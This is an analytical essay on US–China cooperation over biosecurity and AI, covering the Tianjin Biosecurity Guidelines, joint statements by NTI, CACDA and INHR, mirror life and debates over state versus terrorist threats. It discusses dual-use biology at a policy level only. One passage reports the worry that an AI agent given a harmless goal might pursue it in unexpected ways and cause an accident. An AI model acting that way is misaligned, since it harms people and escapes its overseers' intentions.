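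One can see the move from prohibition to graded access as a retreat or as a practical step. A prohibition is clearer and applies to everyone. But knowledge that would help an attacker also helps people who develop vaccines, so a rule that no system may have it was bound to give way to a rule about who may use it. The London approach at least gives regulators something they can act on right away. Its narrower scope is harder to defend. It omits chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as the two conventions, even though the Biological Weapons Convention covers the very weapons the signatories were discussing.

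The English and Chinese versions differ here too. The English says states should "commit to prevention efforts", while the Chinese says they should commit to making those efforts together. The definitions of a non-state actor differ more seriously. The English footnote covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental bodies that intend to misuse AI and are able to. The Chinese footnote covers those acting without a government's authorisation. A criminal gang hired by a government to attack another country's hospitals is therefore a non-state actor under the English definition but probably not under the Chinese one. The US and Chinese governments regularly accuse each other of sponsoring hackers, so they could well disagree about whom the text covers.

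The London text cites controlled studies in which AI systems gave "substantial virology uplift in protocol generation over Internet access alone". A protocol is the written procedure for an experiment. In Beijing two years earlier, the four founders had signed a rule that no AI system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. If the increase is measured against internet access alone, and if writing virology protocols counts as part of designing a weapon, then by the founders' own account AI systems have already broken the rule.

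The signatories could reasonably deny that any system had crossed the Beijing line. Most people who want a virology protocol are virologists, and the signatories said the systems of mid-2025 helped non-experts with only "some steps" of laboratory work. But they did not make this argument in the London text or mention the Beijing line. The founders had wanted in Beijing for the means of testing to exist before there was a serious risk of a system crossing the line, and in London they were still asking governments to build them.

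## What did Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins do together before and after AI entered the discussion?

The London signatories wanted only researchers at vetted institutions to use the most dangerous biological AI systems. Biologists had already spent years asking what an institution should do to deserve that kind of trust. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in Baltimore, and Tianjin University's Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy helped to write one of the better-known answers, a short set of principles for scientists called the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. The two centres held a large meeting in Washington in 2019 and worked on the guidelines in 2021. AI hardly figured in either the meeting or the guidelines. The centres later endorsed a wider text on AI together, but they have not issued one of their own.

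### First exchanges

Accounts differ on when the partnership began. In the South China Morning Post's *Amid tensions over Covid-19 origins, China and the world need to cooperate*, Zha Daojiong, who teaches international politics at Peking University, traced it to 2012. That May, the Hopkins centre, which then had another name and belonged to a Pittsburgh medical group, hosted a conference in Washington on how the two countries respond to epidemics. Rambhia and Anita Cicero, who later became the centre's deputy director, reported on the event in *Improving Epidemic Response*. But the published summary doesn't mention Tianjin, so Zha may have meant the centre's contacts with China in general.

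Tianjin's own records start later. Tianjin University Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy's *TJU-JHU Conference on Biosafety* (2018) dates the first joint conference to 1 February 2017. The year is probably a mistake for 2018, because the centre posted that notice in February 2018, and its later notice, *The 2nd Workshop on Biosafety between TJU and JHU* (2018), describes a June visit by the Americans as their second that year. At the conference, Zhang Weiwen, the synthetic biologist who directs the Tianjin centre, proposed long-term cooperation to Cicero and a Hopkins colleague, Caitlin Rivers.

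The June workshop came the day after a much larger event on the same campus. China's foreign ministry and the UN's disarmament office had organised three days of talks on a code of conduct for biologists under the Biological Weapons Convention. According to the Tianjin centre's notice of the international workshop (2018), more than 100 people from more than 20 countries attended, and Johns Hopkins was among the universities represented. Officials from several Chinese ministries, including defence, also attended. The academic partnership therefore developed alongside a Chinese government project from the start.

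In May 2019 the centres announced a cooperation agreement covering research, joint funding applications and exchanges of scholars and students, as *CBRS of Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2019) records. That July young Chinese scholars, some from the foreign ministry, attended a Hopkins training programme in Washington. The main joint meeting took place the next day.

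### The Washington meeting of July 2019

More than 100 people met at the St. Regis Hotel on 26 July 2019 to discuss synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological parts and organisms. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in the Era of Synthetic Biology* (Rivers, Cicero et al., 2019) lists 16 speakers, nine from American organisations and five from Chinese ones. Officials from the Chinese foreign ministry, the US State Department, the US health department and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spoke, so this was a Track 1.5 meeting by the usual definition. The Open Philanthropy Project, a US grant-maker, sponsored it.

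Sun Youhai, the dean of Tianjin's law school, described China's oversight. China had regulations from 2002 on dual-use technologies, which can serve peaceful or hostile ends, and biosafety guidelines from 2004, revised in 2015. Only people with a specific clearance could store pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Sun considered enforcement the weak point, citing a 2018 project in China that altered the genes of two human embryos in defiance of the regulations. He wanted stronger measures against people who break biosecurity laws.

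Chris Hassell of the US health department described recommendations for overseeing high-risk pathogens and an official resource on safe laboratory practice. Hassell wanted oversight to keep up with the science through a mix of binding law, non-binding guidance and laboratories' own rules. If these two talks are a fair guide, China did not enforce its rules well enough, while the United States relied more on recommendations, so in both countries a good deal depended on the individual laboratory.

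The two governments' representatives agreed that international arrangements were inadequate, but for different reasons. Lyu Xiaodong of the Chinese foreign ministry was dissatisfied with international collaboration. Christopher Park of the State Department said that countries shared too little information about risks, that the BWC could not deal with new risks, and that no single body oversaw dual-use technologies. Sharing more science could address Lyu's complaint, while controlling more of it could address Park's. Both wanted new measures, and Rivers and colleagues emphasise the "many common views" expressed that day.

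Tom Inglesby, the Hopkins centre's director, asked whether states have any right to know when another state is doing work that could let a lethal pathogen spread out of control. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, thought some projects were too risky to do and wanted governments to consider which. Neither question has a recorded answer. The meeting report does not mention verification, on which Washington and Beijing have long differed.

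In Tianjin University's *Chinese Experts Offer Solution to Synthetic Biology Security Challenges*, Zhang gave Chinese readers a blunter account of the risks. A Canadian team had recently built horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, for about $100,000. Zhang concluded that locking dangerous strains in a safe was no longer enough, because people could make viruses using information from the internet. He recommended a government department for biotechnology safety, faster legislation, and a larger role for China in writing international rules.

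The two directors wanted to continue, and the participants tentatively planned another session in China for 2020, but it does not seem to have taken place. The pandemic began that winter, and the centres produced their next substantial work online.

### Where the Tianjin Guidelines came from

The Guidelines began as a Chinese diplomatic proposal. In 2016, China and Pakistan submitted a model code of conduct for biologists, drafted at Tianjin University, to the BWC's five-yearly review conference, and they followed it with another paper in 2018. Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, the North Macedonian diplomat who chaired the 2018 BWC meeting, suggested the Guidelines' name at the Tianjin workshop to acknowledge the hosts.

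The Hopkins centre joined the drafting in January 2021, according to *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists* (Wang, Song and Zhang, 2021). The third partner was the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of more than 140 academies of science, medicine and engineering. Its coordinator, Peter McGrath, drafted and edited parts of the text, according to the IAP's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*. The three organisations held online workshops on 8 April and 26 May with about 20 outside experts. They presented a draft at a BWC webinar in June, and the IAP endorsed the final text on 7 July. Accounts of the number of countries involved range from 15 (Hopkins) to 21 (the Chinese government), perhaps because some include people consulted outside the workshops.

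Both governments supported the work. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics* names an office of the US State Department as the project's funder. In April 2021, the month of the first workshop, the department's annual arms control report raised concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions (Bugos, 2021, *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines*). The workshops went ahead anyway, which is decent evidence that technical cooperation can survive an official dispute, at least when it requires little of either government.

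The Chinese government had tabled an early version of the Guidelines before the Hopkins centre was involved, so its later promotion of the finished text should not be counted as a government taking up an idea from independent scientists. Tianjin, Hopkins and the IAP turned the government's proposal into a text that academies elsewhere could endorse.

### The ten principles

*The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021), a BWC working paper by China and Pakistan, contains the full text of the guidelines. The ten principles fall roughly into four groups.

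| Matter | Principles | What the drafters ask |
|---|---|---|
| Personal conduct | Ethical standards; laws and norms; responsible conduct of research; respect for research participants | Scientists should work for peaceful purposes, know and obey the law, recognise that others could use their work for weapons, and protect human and animal subjects |
| Running and publishing a project | Research process management; dissemination of findings | Scientists and institutions should look for risks at every stage and set up oversight; scientists and journals should weigh benefit against harm when they publish |
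| Duties of organisations | Education and training; role of institutions | Professional bodies should help keep scientists trained; institutions should keep their staff's expertise, equipment and premises from malicious use |
| Relations with others | Public engagement; international cooperation | Scientists should explain benefits and risks to the public, share good practice abroad, and offer help when a biological threat appears |

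"Scientists" here includes people who fund, teach, plan, manage or oversee biological work, in companies as well as universities, so funders share responsibility with laboratories. The obligations are soft. Nearly every sentence uses "should" or "are encouraged to", and the drafters list no dangerous organisms, set no thresholds and provide no penalties. They meant countries and institutions to use the text to write or improve their own codes.

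Suppose a university laboratory works on gene therapy. Doctors often use a harmless virus to carry the treatment into a patient's cells, but some patients' immune systems destroy the virus before it gets there. The laboratory wants to alter the virus so that it evades the immune response. This has obvious medical value, but the same knowledge might help someone make a dangerous virus harder for the body to resist.

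Under the Guidelines, the project's leader would first check the law, then write down how the work could go wrong or help an attacker, both before any experiment and at each later stage. The university would need a committee to review that assessment. The committee might approve the project on condition that the team uses only a virus that cannot reproduce. The leader would train the staff, protect any animals involved, and control access to the materials and data. When the results are ready, the leader and the journal would decide how much to publish. They might publish the evidence that the therapy works but withhold the full list of changes that defeated the immune system.

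Some laboratories already work like this. At the Washington meeting, Lauren Oldfield of the J. Craig Venter Institute described building a herpes virus. The institute had required a review of the project's possible misuse, and the review changed how Oldfield thought about the risks.

The Guidelines give a divided committee no test for deciding whether to approve the project. A committee in Baltimore could approve it while one in Tianjin refused it, and both would have followed the text. Nothing requires either university to tell anyone abroad, which was Inglesby's question, and none of the ten principles rules out a project for being too risky, which was Relman's question. A stricter document would have been more useful to the committee, but academies in so many countries probably would not have endorsed it, and certainly not so quickly.

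### How governments received them

China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, introduced the Guidelines at a BWC meeting of experts on 2 September 2021. China and Pakistan asked the next review conference to endorse them, encourage their voluntary use, and have states share their experience of spreading them. China also sent the text to the UN Secretary-General that month. The State Department, which had paid for the American share of the work, told Bugos that the academies' endorsement was "an excellent first step". It did not comment on China's move at the BWC, evidently feeling no need to help China present the result.

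The review conference met in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022. Both centres made statements there as non-governmental organisations. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022) urged the member states to endorse the Guidelines, and Cicero and a colleague, Gigi Gronvall, took part in a side event about them. CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) reports that endorsement had broad support, but negotiators removed it while trying to reach consensus. *What's Next?* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, also lists the Guidelines among the proposals that states abandoned.

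Neither account identifies who objected. The failure to endorse the Guidelines may have had little to do with their text, since the same negotiations also removed all references to gender and Covid-19, and disputes over Russian allegations about laboratories in Ukraine affected the whole conference. Three days after it ended, CGTN (2022), a Chinese state broadcaster, quoted a foreign ministry spokeswoman as saying that the Guidelines had "received wide support". That was true, but endorsement required consensus, and her quoted remarks do not mention that it failed.

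The World Health Organization responded more favourably. Its 2022 framework on the responsible use of the life sciences cited the Guidelines as the most recent "high-level principles" for people writing codes of conduct, in a passage that the InterAcademy Partnership has reproduced. The Tianjin centre announced this with the headline "WHO deems Tianjin biosecurity guidelines high-level". In the framework, "high-level" means general, although the headline makes it sound like praise for the Guidelines' quality.

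In 2024 the Guidelines gained support from a biosecurity group within the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of nearly 70 countries and international and private organisations. The Global Health Security Agenda's *APP3 Statement on the Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* backs the Guidelines in a single item that begins with the WHO framework. The group consists of experts and leaders from countries and non-governmental bodies, so its support does not commit individual members of the partnership.

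Adoption is harder to find. China and Pakistan declared that they fully subscribe to the Guidelines, but there is no clear case of a country turning them into national rules. The best institutional example is Tianjin University itself. Xue, in *Developing Biosecurity Education for Life Science Researchers Measures at Tianjin University*, describes teaching that the university has organised under the Guidelines. The International Union of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology has sent them to its members, but that doesn't show that any laboratory has changed its practice.

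### What a voluntary code can do

A code of conduct will not stop someone who wants to start an epidemic, and defenders of the Guidelines argue mainly that they help prevent misuse at an earlier stage. Wang and colleagues write that as biotechnology spreads, states can no longer control it through law enforcement alone, so scientists must take part, beginning with their university education. In InterAcademy Partnership's *The Biological Weapons Convention should endorse the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, supporters cite a precedent in chemistry. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons commissioned a similar text, the Hague Ethical Guidelines, in 2015, and major professional associations then built it into chemists' training.

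The comparison with chemistry supports their case less than they suggest. They cite chemists learning the Hague text as evidence of its success, but offer no evidence that it has made misuse rarer. They also attribute part of that success to support from the chemical weapons treaty's organisation. The biological weapons treaty has only a small support unit, and its members dropped their endorsement a few months later.

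A better defence of the Guidelines, though their supporters don't put it quite this way, is that someone who intends harm usually needs things that honest people control, such as training, materials, a laboratory and published methods. A supervisor who has thought about misuse may notice an odd request, and a journal may leave out a crucial detail. The Guidelines address these people, and a voluntary code can make sense for them because most are not resisting it and many have never considered misuse. It works less well for people outside universities and companies. Xue names community laboratories and "biohackers" as a new challenge for biosecurity education.

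AI weakens this defence. If an attacker can use a model to learn a method or correct a failed experiment, they have less need for colleagues who might become suspicious. A code for biologists can't do much about that unless the people who build the models follow a similar one.

### When AI came in

AI appears early in the partnership's papers, but only in passing. *Biotechnology innovation* (Zhang, 2018), a set of slides for a Hopkins forum in Geneva, lists AI among the advances changing humanity's relationship with nature. In Washington the following summer, Patrick Boyle spoke for Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that combined machine learning with synthetic biology. His recorded warning was about biotechnology in general, which was becoming easier to enter as costs fell.

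The 2021 Guidelines do not mention AI, but parts of them would apply to it. They call for measures to prevent the misuse of biological data, and a developer might use data like the gene-therapy laboratory's list of successful alterations to train a biological AI model. A company that trains such a model does "work that includes biological science", so its staff would count as scientists. The makers of a general chatbot probably would not, even if the chatbot answers questions about viruses.

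The Global Health Security Agenda's 2024 statement, which is mostly about AI and emerging technologies, brought the two subjects together. It calls for guardrails on AI models and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, but does not explain how the ten principles should apply to an AI developer. In 2025 Zhang signed the Nuclear Threat Initiative's statement on AI and biosecurity risks (2025). That December both centres endorsed INHR's recommendations, which include a footnote describing the Guidelines as a useful precedent for codes of conduct covering AI models.

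The two centres have not publicly done more together on AI than give that endorsement. There is no sign of a bilateral statement, a joint study or revised Guidelines. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *AIxBio* page lists the centre's work on the subject into mid-2026 and includes nothing written with Tianjin. The list is weak evidence by itself, because it also leaves out the recommendations that the centre did endorse. But most of the policy documents on it are advice to US agencies or commentary on US policy, which shows where the centre has put its effort.

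NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association published the bilateral statement on biosecurity and AI in February 2026, after working together for much less time than Tianjin and Hopkins had. They may have been better placed to do it, because both organisations exist to influence governments on weapons, whereas Tianjin and Hopkins had built their partnership around teaching and the conduct of research.

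## What do the joint texts on AI and biology ask governments to do?

Three joint texts on AI and biology appeared in less than a year, the third in February 2026. The first was a warning that proposed no specific measures. In the second, INHR's drafters recommended that governments have AI models tested for dangerous biological abilities, set up screening of synthetic DNA orders, and share information about threats. In the third, NTI and CACDA called for that screening to be mandatory and said that nobody should ever create "mirror life", a kind of organism that does not yet exist. Most of these requests let governments decide how much to do. None of the drafters mentions any country's biological weapons programme, so they could be criticised for choosing the easier part of the problem.

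### The Global Forum's warning

The first text came in the summer of 2025 from the AIxBio Global Forum, NTI's international group of experts on AI and biology. NTI planned to present it on 13 August at an event beside a BWC working group session. The text remains open for signature and has 43 signatories, up from more than 35 at the launch, according to NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi, Zhang Weiwen and Brian Tse signed from Chinese organisations, alongside Yoshua Bengio, Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. Two signatories, Anjali Gopal of Anthropic and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, work for companies with a direct stake in the matter.

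The signatories argue that AI could make attacks easier and potentially worse, and could also weaken the defences, most of which rely on recognising known threats. DNA suppliers compare orders with known dangerous sequences, health agencies watch for diseases they know how to detect, and vaccines act on targets their makers have studied. An attacker with a good enough design tool might use it to create a version of a known toxin that does the same damage but has a sequence unlike any on the supplier's list.

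The signatories also worry about AI agents, systems that carry out a series of tasks on their own. Agents are getting better at reading the scientific literature, planning experiments and interpreting results, and developers have begun to connect them to laboratory equipment. A malicious user could use one to develop a weapon. The NTI text also warns that an agent with a harmless goal might pursue it in an unexpected way and cause an accident. The two later texts focus less on accidents.

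In their worst case, a sophisticated attacker designs, makes and releases a pathogen more dangerous than any in nature, with results as bad as Covid-19 or much worse. They thought such designs might be feasible within a few years if nobody developed adequate guardrails.

The request is surprisingly vague after such a serious warning. In one sentence near the end, the signatories call on governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to work together on "governance mechanisms, technical guardrails, and other approaches". They don't name a measure, a deadline or a body that should act first, so a government could fairly say it had met the request by setting up a committee.

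NTI published some specific measures at the same time, but under its own name, so they can't be attributed to Yao or Zeng. It wants governments and private funders to pay for research on guardrails for biological AI tools, and funders of the life sciences to weigh biosecurity when awarding grants. Once good practices exist, governments should spread them through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives. Keeping these measures out of the warning probably made it easier to sign, since people from rival countries can agree on a danger long before they agree on how to respond. The Forum has since begun practical work, including a working group on how to test models.

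### The twenty recommendations

INHR's working group agreed on 20 recommendations to governments, which it published in December 2025. Its members had met experts that year at the AI for Good summit, at the BWC in Geneva and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. INHR's *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity & Recommendations for Governments* (2025) announced a 45-minute launch at the UN's Geneva offices with three speakers: Zhang Weiwen, Anita Cicero of Johns Hopkins, and Lieutenant General R. S. Panwar of the United Service Institution of India. The text carries a disclaimer that not every participant necessarily agrees with it. INHR's other version has the same 20 recommendations but a different list of endorsers.

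The drafters considered only harms that could have a global impact, which excludes cases such as a poisoner asking a chatbot about ricin. They cover both general-purpose models, such as chatbots, and biological AI models. They adapted their definition of a general-purpose model from the EU's AI Act and took the basic definitions of biosafety and biosecurity from the World Health Organization (WHO), which was sensible for a group from so many countries. But they never define "capabilities of concern", although the recommendations about testing and open models depend on that phrase. Two governments could therefore adopt the text and test for quite different things. The word "substantially" in the Beijing red line has the same weakness.

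Eight of the 20 recommendations concern testing and industry practice. Governments should make safety evaluations routine and consider what should happen to a model found to be dangerous. They should also carry out or oversee red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and blue-teaming, in which others fix them. For biological AI models, the drafters suggest a risk assessment before development begins. A university or funder could then stop a project before anyone trains the model.

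INHR's drafters recognised that testing biological AI models could itself be dangerous. Suppose a tester asks a model to alter a virus so that it evades the immune system, and the model proposes a dozen changes. The surest way to find out whether they work is to build the virus, but if the model is right, the tester has just made a dangerous pathogen. The drafters want precautions against laboratory checks of this kind and suggest that governments and companies develop safe substitutes. One might be to run the same exercise on a virus that cannot infect people. Some doubt would remain, since skill with a harmless virus may not carry over to a harmful one, but this is clearly better than making a dangerous pathogen.

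The joint texts also call for testers to examine combinations of tools. A chatbot that plans an experiment, a protein model that designs a molecule and a robotic laboratory that makes it might each look acceptable alone, but together they could take a user from a vague idea to a physical sample, and no single developer would have tested the whole chain.

The requests about open-weight models are the most tentative. Governments should analyse the benefits and risks of different ways to release a model, and consider when it might be appropriate to regulate open models with capabilities of concern. The possible limits cover source code, training data, weights and documentation, and the drafters give the example of models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute in Hawaii, warns that bioterrorists could exploit the data and weights that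 people already exchange on public websites. Developers can't recall those copies, so it makes sense to decide on limits before release. But open release helps researchers who could never afford to train such models, and prominent Chinese participants in the IDAIS meetings have defended it. The drafters may have been unable to agree on anything firmer.

They are more definite about DNA, and recommend that governments establish screening policies covering companies that make DNA and RNA to order, the people who use those products, and manufacturers of desktop machines that let laboratories make their own. The machines matter because their owners no longer need to send a sequence to a supplier who might question it. The policies could include "know your customer" rules, like those that require banks to check who is opening an account.

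Two of the recommendations are for each government to name a contact point. One would connect domestic agencies, such as those responsible for national security, disease control and AI, and the other would deal with foreign governments. If a DNA supplier in Tianjin received a suspicious order from a company in Ohio, Chinese officials would know which American office to call. Naming contact points is probably the easiest proposal in the text to carry out. The drafters also want governments to share information about biological threats involving AI, in support of counter-terrorism. This would be much harder, because the information will often come from intelligence services, which have the most to lose by revealing what they know.

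The drafters ask governments to consider a mechanism that would give BWC member states scientific advice about AI and other new technologies. The treaty has no such mechanism. The network of academies that endorsed the Tianjin Guidelines has tested one, and the InterAcademy Partnership's *BWC* notice describes a session on the results in Geneva in December 2024, attended by 26 people in person and more than 50 online. Scientific advisers could tell member states that a new type of model had made some technique easier, but they would have no power to inspect laboratories.

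The recommendations have little formal force. The organisations "recommend governments consider" everything on the list, including the item with the strongest verb, which is to "require" safety evaluations. Five of the individual recommendations also use the word "consider". The drafters accept that mandates may be useful where competition keeps companies from adopting good practices voluntarily, but only if the benefits outweigh the risk of suppressing innovation. Even so, an official drafting a national policy would get more from this text than from the other two. It covers both the company that ships the DNA and the investor who funds an AI start-up and might make biosecurity training a condition of the money.

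### The seven points from the Beijing meeting

More than 20 American and Chinese experts attended the first meeting of NTI and CACDA, held online on 2 April 2024, and NTI reports that they spent part of it defining key terms. The January 2025 agenda, as NTI published it, already contained four themes of the later statement, including training younger specialists. The main addition after the November 2025 meeting in Beijing was mirror life.

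NTI and CACDA call on the international community to:

1. make cooperation against the misuse of biology by non-state actors a shared priority;
2. join international efforts to assess new biological risks, including those from AI;
3. invest in biosecurity, including technical guardrails for AI in biology;
4. pursue mandatory screening of DNA and RNA orders, and of the customers who place them;
5. support experts in writing common standards for the oversight of dual-use research;
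6. develop national and international frameworks to guard against mirror life;
7. keep investing in the next generation of biosecurity leaders.

The fourth point is the most concrete. In INHR's text, screening policies "could" include requirements, whereas NTI and CACDA want them for both orders and customers. Customer checks become more important as AI improves, because they may catch a buyer with no plausible reason for an order even if a disguised sequence gets past a list of known dangers.

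However, they add that the requirements should be "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices". This could simply mean that each country will write the rule in its own legal form, which is unavoidable. It could also let a country with weak practices claim that it already meets the standard. Either way, the two countries' rules may differ, and a buyer turned away by a strict supplier could try a laxer one abroad. The signatories don't say which sequences suppliers should look for or who would check the suppliers, and they don't mention the desktop machines.

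It is also odd that the two organisations, one American and one Chinese, address neither government by name, since they were writing after talks between experts from both countries. CACDA may not have wanted to be seen instructing its own government, given its ties to the foreign ministry. Appealing to the international community avoids offending anyone, but it leaves no particular ministry obliged to respond.

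The joint statement by NTI and CACDA does not mention open-weight models or the testing of AI systems. In a separate framework, NTI has argued that only validated users should have access to biological AI models that add to biosecurity risks, but the joint statement contains nothing that specific. The two organisations plan to continue the dialogue, although Yassif has since left the NTI post she held when she signed it.

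### Mirror life

The firmest commitment in the three texts concerns mirror life, a danger that has little to do with AI. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other without being identical, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost only left-handed amino acids, the units of proteins, and right-handed sugars. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) defines mirror life as organisms made entirely of molecules with the opposite handedness. Nobody has made such an organism, and evolution could not produce one because it works in small steps and all the molecules would have to flip at once.

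A mirror bacterium could be dangerous because living things recognise each other's molecules by shape. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, and so might the viruses and other predators that keep natural bacteria in check. It could then spread through soil and water as well as through the organisms it infects. Most antibiotics would not work against it because they also depend on molecular shape. Scientists might develop a vaccine for people, but they could hardly protect every threatened species.

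In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries, including China and the United States, published an assessment in *Science*. JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* lists Inglesby, George Church, Kevin Esvelt and David Relman among the authors, and all four also signed the Global Forum's warning. At the 2019 Washington meeting, Relman wanted governments to consider which projects were too risky to do, and NTI and CACDA have now named one such project.

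The *Science* paper says that nobody should create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that the danger is not extraordinary, and it invites others to challenge its analysis. The two organisations go further in their joint statement, reaffirming a shared view that such organisms should "never" exist. The paper's position is better science because it can change with the evidence, but a flat prohibition is easier for a government to turn into a rule.

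The prohibition on mirror life was also unusually easy to agree on. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) compares mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons. When governments began discussing controls on the bomb in 1946, the United States had already used it, and other countries were reluctant to give up the option. Mirror bacteria are probably at least ten years away and offer little that anyone would want. Their most plausible use is to manufacture mirror-image molecules for medicines, which chemists can already make without a living organism. So China and the United States would be giving up something that neither has or appears to need. Preventing mirror life would still be a considerable achievement, but an agreement to do so would be little evidence that the two countries could give up something they value.

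It is hard to decide where research should stop, because a laboratory could make longer and longer mirror proteins for good medical reasons and end up with many of the parts of a mirror cell. According to the WHO, some scientists would draw the line at a mirror version of the ribosome, which a cell uses to build proteins. Cuéllar and colleagues considered the red lines still unclear in October 2025. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers have suggested a global forum to define them, in a brief that United Nations University summarises. In their sixth point, NTI and CACDA set an absolute aim but ask only for "frameworks", without specifying how to achieve it.

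Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that a determined effort costing $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps with help from AI, might shorten the ten years. They would start by asking funders to promise not to fund such an effort. In 2025 they knew of nobody pursuing mirror bacteria, and several scientists who once did now oppose the idea. But four months later the WHO wrote that scientists had begun early work in that direction. The two accounts may differ over whether work on the components counts.

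### How the three texts compare

| | Global Forum statement, 2025 | Twenty recommendations, December 2025 | Seven points, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | Governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society | Governments | "The international community" |
| Force of the verbs | Weak: "work together to develop" | Mostly weak: governments should "consider" the whole list; one "require", for safety evaluations | Moderate: "pursue", "invest", "develop"; "mandatory" for screening |
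| Open models | Nothing | Consider when to limit access to code, data, weights and documentation | Nothing |
| Screening of DNA and RNA orders | A warning that AI could help attackers evade it | Policies for suppliers, users and makers of desktop machines | Mandatory for orders and customers, in line with each country's laws |
| State weapons programmes | Nothing direct; attackers are "malicious actors" | No programme named; reaffirm the norm against biological weapons and strengthen the BWC | Nothing; the stated aim is to stop non-state actors |

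The February text is firmer than the December one on screening, but it contains no instructions for AI developers, so the joint texts did not become steadily stronger.

### Terrorists first, states later

The opening paragraph of the NTI and CACDA text limits its subject to non-state actors. The INHR text mentions counter-terrorism twice. The Global Forum statement does not specify who the attacker would be, but it warns that weaker defences could raise the "perceived tactical utility of bioweapons", and tactics are usually a concern of armies. Its worst case, an attacker able to design, produce and release a new pathogen, also sounds more like a government laboratory than a terrorist cell.

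The view that states are the greater danger has good support. In March 2026 the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, held a biosecurity workshop for specialists from government, the military, universities and industry. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants judged threats by capability and intent. They thought that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were almost certainly capable of developing biological weapons, and that Russia and North Korea probably had significant stockpiles. They were much less sure of these states' intentions, though they thought North Korea would probably use such weapons in a major war with South Korea.

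The same participants thought that almost no terrorist group wants biological weapons. Terrorists generally want a dramatic attack that the public will immediately connect with their cause, and an outbreak is slow and hard to trace. Apocalyptic cults are an exception, but they are few and small. The participants doubted that AI would make much difference, since an attacker must still store, transport and spread the agent. If the participants are right, the joint texts address the less likely kind of attacker.

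Buchanan and colleagues are not entirely consistent about how hard biological weapons are to make. They write in their summary that the technical barriers seem low and that nobody has a good explanation for why the weapons have gone almost unused, but later report that making a usable weapon will probably remain too difficult for individuals and small cults. The second judgement is the one that matters for AI, and it is a forecast about a technology that changes every few months. If small groups with terrible intentions have so far lacked only the skill, a tool that supplies it is a good reason to worry about them in particular.

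The U.S. State Department (2025) accused Russia and North Korea of maintaining offensive biological weapons programmes in violation of the BWC. It was less definite about China. It assessed that China had such a programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, but said it could not tell whether China had eliminated it. It also repeated earlier concerns about toxin research at China's military medical institutions and judged that China could probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work with weapons applications. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) maintains in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that China has always met all its obligations.

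These are one rival's accusations against another, and outsiders can check little of what is in the public report. Some of the Livermore participants were sceptical for that reason. But the dispute shows why the joint texts don't address the subject. CACDA could not have signed a text that treated the American findings as credible, and no American organisation would have signed one that repeated Chinese allegations about US biological work, which the Livermore participants called disinformation.

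The proposed measures would also do little against a powerful state. A military laboratory can make its own DNA, pass any customer check and run AI models on its own computers. Controls designed for terrorists could still hinder weaker states, though the joint texts don't make this argument. North Korea, according to the State Department, obtains biological equipment and materials from abroad, and a supplier that examined its customers properly might notice a front company. Limits on open weights would also affect a government that could not train a comparable model itself.

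The argument for starting with non-state actors is mostly that Washington and Beijing could both accept it. The Diplomat's *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue Should Start With an Eye on Chem-Bio* (2024) recommended that official talks begin with tools that neither country wants terrorists to have. Members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have since suggested what this might involve. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, proposes common limits on the information AI models provide about biology, chemistry and hacking, so that an attacker cannot switch to the more permissive country's model. Chan also proposes that the two governments share information about people who have tried to misuse AI. An emergency line would help if a group made its attack look as if it came from the other country.

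Responding to Chan, Zheng Lefeng points out that none of this requires either country to restrain its own AI development. US voters might accept it too. In a YouGov poll that NTI commissioned with ReThink Media, nearly 80 per cent of registered voters said that working with China on catastrophic threats, including bioterrorism and AI, served national security.

The supporters only hint at a stronger argument, which is that a country that screens its own DNA orders becomes somewhat safer even if its rival does nothing. It can therefore act on a joint statement without trusting the other side, whereas a promise not to build weapons is worth having only if the other side keeps it. *AI Dialogue with China*, by the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, notes that the Soviet Union began a vast secret biological weapons programme immediately after signing the BWC, while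 other countries kept to the treaty. R Street concludes that the United States should talk to China about AI and accept voluntary norms, but not formal limits that nobody can verify. This objection would apply to an unverifiable pledge on state programmes, but not to DNA screening.

Zheng credits the nuclear non-proliferation system with keeping the bomb from terrorists, but that system began with states. Governments first controlled nuclear materials and exports, which made the materials harder for terrorists to get. Zheng argues that AI is different because it is cheap, easy to copy and already in private hands, so controls on governments alone would miss most of the people who have it. This is true of AI models, but less true of the laboratories, equipment and pathogens that a biological weapon also needs, many of which governments own or license.

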